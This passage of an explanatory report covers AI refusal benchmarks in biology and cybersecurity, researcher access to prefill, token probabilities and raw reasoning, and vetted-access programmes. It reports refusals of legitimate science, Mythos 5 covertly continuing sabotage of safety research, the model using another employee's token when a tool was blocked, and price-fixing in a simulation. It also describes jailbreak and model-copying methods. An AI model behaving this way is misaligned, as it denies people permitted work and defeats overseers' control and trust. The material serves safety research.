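0.899 × 0.517 × 0.661 ≈ 31%.

In practice, a model that refuses one step for a given protein is probably more likely to refuse the next, so more projects than this would finish without a refusal.

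### The filter or the model

Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates to its access path more than to its models' weights. An access path is everything between the user and the weights, including filters and any instructions the developer adds. After adjusting for task and risk level, they found the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others. That estimate is imprecise because the test included only four Anthropic models, and the plausible range is about 6 to 78.

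The study's main argument is that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard messages rather than a separate judgement each time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study automatically gives that code to any reply that a provider's filter blocks.

The filter blocks are better evidence. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts, every refusal by an Anthropic model came from a filter. The researchers also tested a smaller set of prompts with four other conversation setups, including one that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Anthropic models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across these setups, while those of three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points. A filter that largely ignores the surrounding instructions would produce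 this pattern, although the study does not confirm the mechanism.

A blocked scientist loses the answer either way, but a developer can correct a filter more easily than a model's weights.

### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

Kimi K2.6 refused the most in this test, but it refused work on human proteins almost as often as work on toxins. To measure how well a model distinguishes the two, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J,

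J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused).

"Dual-use" here means the toxins and tightly controlled organisms. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the highest score in the test, 0.787, although six models refused more often.

J counts both errors equally, and a developer may not. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt and 33.3% of the harmless ones, while Grok let through 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and refused 3.0% of the harmless ones. Suppose letting through one dual-use prompt is as bad as w wrongful refusals. With equal numbers of both kinds, Opus 4.6 does better when

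0.333 < 0.183w + 0.030,

which means when w is above about 1.7. Harmless requests are far more common in real use. With 99 of them for every dual-use request, w would have to be above about 164. Someone worried about a pandemic might accept that figure, so J cannot settle which model is better.

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as much work on human proteins as Opus 4.6, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not improve there, and its only gain was a small rise in refusals for the middle group, from 91.5% to 96.2%. Stricter blocking might also have made Opus 4.7 harder to jailbreak, but the benchmark does not test that.

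The score also depends on whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of them, for a J of 0.132. It refused 96% of the 15 plainly harmful prompts, and calculating J from those prompts instead raises it to 0.922. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so the model's low score may partly come from helping with legitimate work.

Refusal rates also don't count partial answers. Gemini gave partial answers, with caveats or omissions, to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. The researchers did not assess whether the partial answers would help someone cause harm or be enough for a legitimate scientist.

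### Hazards hidden in files

A person with bad intentions has a reason to avoid alarming words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safeguards would detect a hazard that was not visible in the request. The researchers ran 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent that can open files, run programs and work through many steps.

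The 61 Routine tasks come from published research, though many mention pathogens or toxins. One asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. The 46 Red-Team tasks resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in attached data. One asks how to produce and purify the protein in an attached file, without mentioning that the protein is a toxin.

The 16 combinations refused 7% to 74% of the Routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly all refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model started work. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

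Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react mainly to surface wording. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between refusals of Routine and Red-Team tasks across the combinations. But that correlation would also appear if some developers were stricter than others, since a stricter system refuses more of both kinds of task. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is better evidence for their conclusion.

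That result depends on the choice of tasks. The benchmark uses Routine tasks chosen because they were likely to trigger a filter, and Red-Team tasks written to avoid triggering one. It therefore shows that a careful person can hide a hazard from these filters, but it cannot measure how often they miss real attackers or block an average biologist.

The researchers also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% before. But in one harness, GPT-5.5's own refusals rose to 20% of all Routine tasks, from 4% when it was asked to do the work. Asking a model to look for danger may make it more suspicious of all tasks. The filters blocked many tasks before the models could judge them, so these comparisons rest on few decisions.

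LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Boyle is one of the 16 researchers who wrote the paper, so his complaint is not independent support for the benchmark. Half of the 16 work at American Wetware or LatchBio, biotechnology companies with an interest in models that refuse less.

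### Questions that models should answer

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on shorter questions, without tools or files. The researchers' employer, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had 15 experts write 542 prompts. For a general user, models should refuse 398 of these and answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

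Refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most high-risk prompts of any model but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless prompts, and the other heavily protected Claude models answered 86% to 89%.

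Most of these wrongful refusals involved questions close to dangerous subjects, so a clearer line between harmless and dangerous knowledge should prevent many of them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore calls the trade-off "real but bounded". This is more reassuring for students of general biology than for people who work on vaccines or biosecurity, whose ordinary questions are close to that line.

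The researchers tested four models again on July 2, a few weeks after the first run. The table gives the percentage of high-risk prompts that each refused.

| Model | First run | July run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 |

None of the four changed by more than about two percentage points on the harmless prompts. Gemini's improvement is the best evidence in these studies that a developer can block more of the dangerous requests with almost no effect on harmless ones. All of its refusals came from the model in the first run, but nearly all came from a filter in the second. Marshall and colleagues did not try jailbreaks, though, so the new filter may stop only people who ask directly. The 144 harmless prompts could also miss wrongful blocks in more specialised work.

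The changes can also make a benchmark result out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same. A laboratory that chose Gemini in May because it rarely refused might have found it much stricter in July.

Developers have begun to cite BioTIER. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts as 64.6%, the second highest of 13 models. Beam handled 97.2% of the harmless prompts as expected, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others. The gap between Beam and the next-lowest model is less than one prompt out of 144. The report also warns that a high refusal rate does not measure how much refusing legitimate requests harms users.

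### Which refusals count as correct

The three benchmarks treat the same refusal differently.

| Benchmark | Refusal counts as correct for | Refusal counts as a cost for | Treatment of partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | Protein design involving toxins or tightly controlled organisms, and 15 plainly harmful prompts | The same kinds of design on human proteins | Recorded separately from refusals |
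| BioSecBench-Refusal | Tasks with a hidden hazard | Tasks from published research, though some developers may reasonably refuse them | An attempt to answer counts as acceptance |
| BioTIER | Catastrophic subjects for nearly everyone, and dual-use subjects for unverified users | Ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects | An answer if it contains what the user asked for, otherwise a refusal |

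Wintermute and colleagues include the antivenom request among their Routine tasks, so refusing it counts as a loss of access to legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues put proteins labelled as toxins in their dual-use group, so refusing a similar request would improve a model's score. A model with a perfect refusal rate on that group might therefore be blocking a good deal of medical research.

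Marshall and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by making the right answer depend on the user. They recommend that models help verified scientists with institutional oversight on dual-use subjects, but not the general public. Their published scores assume a general user, so a model still gets credit for refusing a vaccine researcher's dual-use question.

The benchmarks also test different kinds of work. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the protein-design prompts about human proteins, about 44% of the Routine agent tasks and at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless questions. SecureBio concludes that few general-access models over-refuse legitimate science. That seems right for people asking questions, but the other two benchmarks suggest that models refuse far more often when people ask them to carry out research.

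Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts in RefusalBench, including nearly all those involving human proteins, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones. Neither study explains the difference. The different tasks may account for some of it, or the two teams may have accessed the model through services with different filters. Until the cause is known, the top of the range from 0.1% to 94.6% is weak evidence of how Kimi itself behaves.

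### Cases from public health and security

Benchmarks cannot show whether a refusal delayed anything important. Individual cases could, but most of the public ones come with little detail.

The most serious example comes from The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not report what they asked, how long they were blocked or how this affected the outbreak response, so it gives no basis for estimating the harm.

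In the Hacker News post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user pell describes asking Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. According to pell, Opus 4.7's safety filters paused the chat and showed a notice that they occasionally pause "normal, safe chats", with an option to continue with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Nobody appears to have verified the post, but a filter that reacts to pathogen names would plausibly behave this way.

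The offer of Sonnet 4 fits the BioTIER results, in which that model refused only 28.1% of the high-risk prompts, compared with 95.5% for Opus 4.7. A person with a harmless question would therefore probably get an answer, though from a less capable model. A person with a dangerous question might get one too, which is acceptable only if the older model has too little knowledge to help much.

After Nigeria's government called for work on a Lassa fever vaccine, a vaccine researcher there asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help with an early computational stage of the design. ChatGPT and Claude limited their help, while DeepSeek gave substantially more, and the researcher now plans to test the results in the laboratory. This is the researcher's own account and does not include the full exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell how much the first two models withheld or whether DeepSeek's advice was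 good. The refusals seem to have delayed the researcher and limited the choice of tools without stopping the project.

Public complaints about refusals are common in computer security but often vague. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that restrictions hinder network defenders and people who study attacks, but it names no affected person and gives no figures. Google and Anthropic provide better evidence that filters interrupt such work, as both have reported false alarms on harmless security or coding requests.

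### "Fix this code"

A user might paste part of a web server's software into a chat and write "fix this code". If the code has a security flaw, the model has to find it before repairing it, and the repaired version shows where the flaw was. The person who maintains the server needs this help, but an attacker could copy the same code from a public website, send the same message and then look for servers that still run the old version.

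If a code owner and an attacker send identical messages asking a model to find and fix a security flaw, a classifier cannot tell them apart. Asking who owns the code would not help much, since the attacker can lie. Giving the repair without an explanation would not help much either, because the attacker can compare the two versions to see what changed. A refusal stops both people for the moment, but the flaw remains, and the attacker can look for it with another model.

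If the pasted code is an attack program that keeps crashing, "fix this code" is a request to help finish the attack. A classifier has a better chance of catching this request, since what the program does often reveals its purpose. But blocking it would also deny help to a penetration tester who has permission to attack that system.

Whether a model should help repair a software flaw depends on whether maintainers or attackers benefit more from the answer. A maintainer who repairs a flaw can protect every user of the software, while an attacker benefits only until people install the repair, so models should help with repairs by default. The case is weaker for software that people rarely update, such as the programs in industrial equipment, where a published repair may help attackers for years.

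Biologists face the same problem, and developers sometimes consider more than the request itself. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company did not know whether the scientists were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. Anthropic acted because they had got around geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work.

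Rewording blocked requests to hide their subject is a useful warning sign, but honest users sometimes have reasons to do it too. A scientist whose harmless question about a virus keeps triggering a filter may remove the virus's name or describe the work more vaguely, which looks like concealment to someone reviewing the account. Frequent false alarms can make real attackers harder to spot because they lead legitimate users to behave in similar ways.

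### What people do after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can reword the request, give up or try another model, and the harm depends heavily on which they do. Mistaken refusals that users can get past with ten seconds of rewording are only a nuisance, even if they are common, but a rare one can do a lot of harm if it makes people abandon useful work.

Explaining the purpose of a request seems unlikely to help much with the strictest filters. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every prompt about the two riskier groups of proteins when told that the user was a credentialed researcher. The description was in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when users reword their own messages.

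A blocked user can usually switch to another model. In that benchmark, 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the work on human proteins, so a blocked protein designer could probably get an answer elsewhere. The other model's answer may be worse, though, and a company that has approved only one provider may not allow its staff to switch.

Attackers can also switch to a more permissive model. The most permissive model in BioTIER answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. BioTIER does not check whether answers are accurate, however, so some of them may not be useful. Marshall and colleagues argue that one developer's strict policy gives limited protection while comparably capable models remain permissive. The benefit of a refusal and the loss to a legitimate user then both depend on how much better the strict model is than the alternatives.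 SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of those with freely available weights.

There seem to be no public data on how many users reword their request, give up or switch to another tool after a refusal. Anthropic's fallback rate for Fable 5 does not measure whether users got what they needed from the substitute. Counting later messages would not be enough either, because someone who stops after a refusal may have abandoned the work, found the answer elsewhere or realised that the request was a bad idea.

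Reviewers in OpenAI's safe-completions study more often preferred replies that gave safe, partial help over replies from a model trained to refuse. Their preferences don't measure what users lose when a model refuses. The reviewers compared replies to other people's prompts about illegal behaviour, so the result may not apply to a scientist who needs one missing detail to continue an experiment.

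Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous replies, could show how often users prefer an answer to a refusal. But a voter can prefer an answer that the model should have withheld. Someone trying out models for fun also loses little when one refuses, so the votes would measure annoyance better than lost work.

In 2025, OpenAI rerouted sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, and some users complained because they wanted the model they had chosen. The complaints are evidence that some people value control over which model answers, even when they still get a reply. They are a poor measure of how many people object, because users who preferred the new reply or did not notice the change had little reason to post about it. They also cannot show whether the rerouting helped the vulnerable users it was meant to protect.

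Developers could measure how much refusals hinder users without switching off their safeguards. A classifier that blocks scores above 0.50 would stop a harmless request scoring 0.51 and allow one scoring 0.49, even though the two are probably much alike. By comparing what users do after each, a developer could estimate how many more people abandon their task because of the block. The estimate would apply only to requests near the threshold, but these are the ones a slightly looser filter would let through.

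## What outside researchers lose

A researcher studying how Claude behaves can't switch to another model, as a chemist who gets a refusal often can. Safety testers often need the same tools as attackers. Developers have withdrawn or restricted several tools that outside researchers used, partly to make models harder to jailbreak and partly to make them harder to copy.

### Prefill

Anthropic's documentation once presented partial-turn prefill, in which a user writes the start of Claude's reply and Claude continues it, as an ordinary feature under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". For example, a programmer who wanted a list could supply the opening bracket. From Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, Anthropic has not generally offered this feature to outside users, and models without it return an error if a request uses it.

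Prefill lets a researcher test behaviour that a model would rarely start on its own. If a model agrees to sabotage a project once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who waits for that case learns very little about what the model does next. With prefill, the tester can start the model partway through the sabotage and see whether it stops or carries on.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind on Mythos 5 before its release, and Anthropic published the results in the system card. The institute gave the model a record of work in which it appeared to have already begun compromising AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued compromising the research 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In a second test, Mythos 5 started the work itself and did not compromise the research, so the second test alone would have missed the problem.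 The institute cautions that the model may never encounter a situation like the first test in real use.

Attackers use prefill to get past the first few words of a reply, where refusals usually occur. Anthropic gave no reason in its note on the withdrawal, but prefill's use in jailbreaking is well known and probably explains at least part of the decision.

Programmers have a good substitute in structured outputs, a setting that forces replies into a fixed format. Researchers can write complete earlier replies in the model's voice and see how it reacts, which Anthropic calls full-turn prefill. This substitute is weaker because the model can still open its next reply with a refusal, but it does reveal differences between models. In Anthropic's own audit, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to full-turn prefill as the older Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Opus 4.8.

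### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

With these numbers, a researcher can measure how close a model is to giving a dangerous answer even if it never gives one during the test. Without them, the researcher has to ask many times and count. Estimating a probability p with a relative standard error r takes about

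n ≈ (1 − p) / (p r²)

replies. If a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, an estimate with a standard error of one fifth of that value takes about 2,500 replies. If it gives the answer 0.01% of the time, the same precision takes about 250,000.

The AI Security Institute had token probabilities for its work on Mythos 5, through access that Anthropic does not offer the public. It used them in new methods for making test scenarios look more like real use.

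An attacker can use the same numbers to refine a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses two versions of a harmful request, but the probability that it starts by agreeing is 0.001% for the first and 0.1% for the second. The replies look alike, but an attacker who can see the probabilities knows to develop the second version.

Probabilities also help people copy a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in 2024 that an outsider could use the probabilities from commercial services to reconstruct one layer of a production model, for less than $20 in the case of two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Even without such an attack, a rival can learn more about a model from a list of probabilities than from the single word it outputs, so each exchange is more useful as training data.

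Repeated sampling can replace some of what researchers lose. A well-funded laboratory can pay for 250,000 replies, but a student probably cannot. Sending a harmful request that many times is also likely to attract the developer's attention.

### Raw reasoning

A model's reasoning can show whether it recognised a problem before it acted. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. An observer who saw only the action could not have told whether the model had noticed anything wrong.

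The AI Security Institute had full access to the models' reasoning in its sabotage test. When Mythos 5 was given a record that included reasoning and continued the sabotage, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 69% of cases, which the institute describes as covert behaviour. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 0%, but that model continued the sabotage so rarely that the comparison rests on few cases.

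Most outsiders cannot run this test. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the raw text, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google moved Gemini to summaries in 2025. A summary helps someone follow an answer, but it may leave out the sentence a safety researcher is looking for.

Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The user sends these back with each new message so that Claude can draw on its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how a user can get around the encryption by editing the conversation before a block and getting Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The company says that people who copy its models do this on an industrial scale, sometimes through thousands of fake accounts, and that the copies can gain Claude's abilities without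 its safeguards.

The API now checks that everything before a reasoning block is unchanged. The check applies to every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models. If the earlier text has changed, the API rejects the request unless the user chooses to have the affected reasoning removed.

Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses, including a common type of experiment. Suppose an agent deletes some files, and a researcher suspects that an earlier remark about nobody monitoring it contributed. The obvious test is to remove the remark, keep everything else, and run the next step many times. Under the new rule, removing the remark also removes the reasoning that came after it. The two versions then differ in both the remark and the reasoning, and either could explain a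 change in behaviour.

The researcher can make the comparison fair again by removing the reasoning from both versions, but neither version then matches the conversation that took place. The check does less harm to planned experiments than to investigations of something that has already happened, because Anthropic's rules allow users to add messages at the end of a conversation. A researcher can copy one conversation, add the remark to half of the copies, and let each continue.

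Raw reasoning has limits as evidence. Late in training, Mythos 5's reasoning on a card puzzle became almost unreadable, with invented jargon and strings of emojis. But Anthropic could report this only because its staff could see the text. An outside researcher who received the reasoning as encrypted blocks would not know this had happened.

### Adversarial testing and account bans

To measure how well a safeguard works, a researcher has to send it many harmful requests, often rewording the same one many times. Criminals do the same, so banning accounts for this behavior is a reasonable way to slow them down, but researchers can be banned too. Anthropic bans accounts that it catches copying Claude, and in September 2024 OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access to o1 after they tried to make it reveal its reasoning.

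The danger to a researcher grows with the size of the study. If each adversarial request had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a ban, a study with 10,000 requests would have a

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of losing its account before the end. A university group that shares one account could lose it for all its other projects too.

Outsiders still do this work. In July 2026, for example, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in several flagship models. But nobody can count the studies that people abandoned or never started because they feared a ban, and the researchers who go ahead may be the ones with permission or little to lose.

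Bug bounties are the usual substitute, since the developer invites the attacks. But the developer also sets the rules, and the Fable 5 bounty excluded highly automated attacks. Researchers can run models with freely available weights on their own computers without risking a ban, but these copies lack the filters that protect commercial services.

### Refusals of safety research

Safety researchers also encounter ordinary refusals. A 2025 forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, describes a small experiment by someone who wanted a harmless companion to HarmBench. The author asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful requests, each with its background text, as safe passages of the same length and technical level. Each model received every item three times, and the author compared refusals with and without the phrase "for AI safety research".

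The phrase made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered, but its answers were incomplete or poorer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned first, completed the task. The author concluded that cautious public models might be less useful for safety research by default.

The experiment is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. Running the same 100 items three times shows how much a model's answers vary, but does not add new items. Every item contained a harmful request, so the results cannot show how the phrase affects ordinary research questions. Many jailbreaks also claim a research purpose, and the models may have learned to distrust any such claim. Testing a different phrase, such as "for a school newsletter", would have helped show whether mentioning safety research was the cause.

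Newer models seem to refuse safety research requests less often. Anthropic tests its models with single messages that ask for programming help with an obvious AI safety purpose, and Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model the company had tested. The AI Security Institute independently found the same trend. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 never fully refused to help with safety research and partly refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7.

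Yet in June 2026, users reported that Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, was flagging papers on AI alignment. Such reports cannot show how often this happened, but they are compatible with the test results because Fable 5's users reach the model through a filter. Let f be the share of a researcher's requests that the filter flags, m the model's own refusal rate on the rest, and s the refusal rate for flagged requests. The rate the researcher experiences is

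(1 − f)m + fs.

The AI Security Institute's figures give rough values for m and s: 7.2% for the main model and 15.5% for Opus 4.8, which takes over flagged requests in the Claude apps. If the filter flags 2% of requests, the total is about 7.4%, close to the main model's rate alone. If it flags half of them, the total is about 11%. On the API, a flagged request gets no answer by default, so s is 100%, and flagging half of requests brings the total to about 54%.

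The value of f depends on the kind of safety research. A request for help with code that plots a model's activations contains nothing about weapons or hacking, but someone studying jailbreaks has to paste them in, which may trigger a filter whatever the purpose. When Anthropic ran about 440 simulated investigations that tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, the system switched to an Opus model in more than half of the conversations.

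In Anthropic's test of programming help, Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but less often than any older model. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the difference between them must come from the safeguards or from chance. The result is good news for people who write safety tools, but the test was too narrow to reassure people who study attacks.

Researchers who test Fable 5 on misuse are partly measuring Opus 4.8 if they ignore the fallback notices, which show when Opus 4.8 has answered in Fable 5's place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so a set of "Fable 5.2" answers can come from three models. But Andon Labs, a company that has models run simulated vending businesses,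 saw no fallbacks in its tests of Fable 5, so its findings about price-fixing describe Fable 5 itself.

### Results that others cannot repeat

Fable 5 kept its name throughout the summer of 2026, but the system that users reached under that name changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5 | Results it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | A visible switch to Opus 4.8 replaced the hidden limits on AI development | Tests of machine-learning skill |
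| July 1 | Anthropic added a classifier to block the reported bypass | Jailbreak success and refusals in routine programming |
| August | Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it | Refusals in biology |

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on the July classifier when the model returned. A jailbreak that worked in June might have failed in July, so someone trying to confirm the original report could not easily tell whether the jailbreak had never worked or Anthropic had since blocked it. Google's models raise the same difficulty, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals jumped between the two BioTIER runs.

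A model's default instructions, called the system prompt, can also affect researchers' results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, instead of retraining the model. A researcher who uses the API without that prompt could therefore get worse answers than one who uses the same model on the website.

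Sharing transcripts has also become less useful. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and two smaller models, Anthropic allows only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, to use it. The company says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and stops banned users from moving their collections to new accounts. The restriction also prevents a second research team from resuming a published conversation with its original reasoning, although the team can still read the visible part.

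Researchers can reduce these problems by recording the date, the interface and every fallback notice. They can also send a fixed set of harmless control prompts each time they run a test. If the filter blocks 5 of 500 control prompts in June and 40 in July, a change in the main results may come mostly from the filter rather than the model.

These precautions help detect a change but cannot restore the old system. Developers could do more at little risk by numbering each version of a filter and including the number with every response. Anthropic did something similar when it described its own investigations of Fable 5 as using the classifiers "as they existed in early June".

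### The same tools in attackers' hands

If a developer offers prefill, token probabilities or raw reasoning to every researcher, attackers can use them too. The case for restricting these features is strongest when a single successful attack would do serious damage. One prefill attack could yield dangerous instructions, so limiting each account to a few prefilled requests a day would give little protection.

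A developer could give every account a small allowance of readable reasoning, because copying a model takes a large amount of data. Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5 used about 2,900 sessions, and many useful studies need far fewer. Training a rival model on Claude's reasoning probably takes many more than 2,900.

Someone could get around the allowance by opening fake accounts. With a limit of 500 pieces of reasoning per account, a person with 5,000 accounts could collect 2.5 million. The allowance would protect the model only if the developer checked who was behind each account, which costs money and excludes people who cannot prove who they are.

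Researchers can use models with freely available weights, where they can prefill replies, read the reasoning and calculate every probability. Such models are good for studying how a type of attack works, but the results may not hold for a particular commercial model. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview, a close relative from the same company, so a test on a more distant model would be a poor predictor of Mythos 5's behavior.

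The AI Security Institute found that difference because Anthropic gave it access before release. To its credit, Anthropic published the result even though it was unfavourable. But an outside researcher who doubted the 69% figure for covert behaviour could not repeat the test without readable reasoning.

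## Vetted access to less restricted models

Developers also make exceptions for security professionals and some scientists, as Anthropic did for the AI Security Institute. In a vetted-access programme, the developer checks who applicants are and what work they do, then gives those it approves looser filters or a model trained to refuse less, so they can get answers that other users are refused.

### What a check on the person adds

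Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit in the same words, and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier cannot tell the criminals from the others, so the developer has to either help all of them or refuse all of them.

Now suppose the developer helps only approved users. Let a_h be the share of the honest users who end up with approval and a_m the share of the criminals who do. Then

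odds after vetting = odds before vetting × (a_h / a_m),

where the odds are the number of honest users for each criminal. If half of the honest users apply and 90% of those pass, a_h is 0.45. If one criminal gets through, a_m is 0.01. The odds rise from 99 to 1 to 4,455 to 1, which no change to the classifier's threshold could achieve.

5,445 honest users still get no answer, and 4,950 of them never applied. The benefit depends on how many people apply as well as on how well reviewers spot liars. An easier form would bring in more honest users but probably also more criminals, so vetting also has to balance the two errors.

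Checking applicants' identity is also easier than checking their purpose, and a criminal can still pass an identity check. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence.

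### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a sample prompt that asks for a tool to bypass the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, refused, even for users with Daybreak Blue, an access tier that removes the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for users in the more permissive Daybreak Red tier, answered the prompt.

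On a larger internal set of advanced requests, Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test therefore came from its weights rather than its filters. Blue should help more with ordinary defensive work, which the filters sometimes block.

A model that completes a request may not do it well. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. An approved tester may therefore want both models.

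In a published test, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, five times each, under the safeguards for different levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results.

| Level of access | Trials that hit a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No vetted access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
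| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access. The 67.6% must come from a different number of runs, since no whole number of successes in 50 gives that rate. On these tasks the filters gave no protection against Red Team users, so safety depended on vetting, monitoring and the terms users had accepted.

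In many of the 46 blocked trials, the block may be correct, because Defense Access does not cover simulated attacks. The test does not measure how often the filters interrupt approved users analysing malware, which Defense Access permits.

### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic began with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave its partners access to Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams access to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 partners and grew to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new partners came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

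On October 6 the company merged the two. The table shows the terms in early December from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
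| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

All tiers include the Mythos models. Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also automatically blocks Red Team users' attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. The US government helps review every applicant for Specialized Access, though Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

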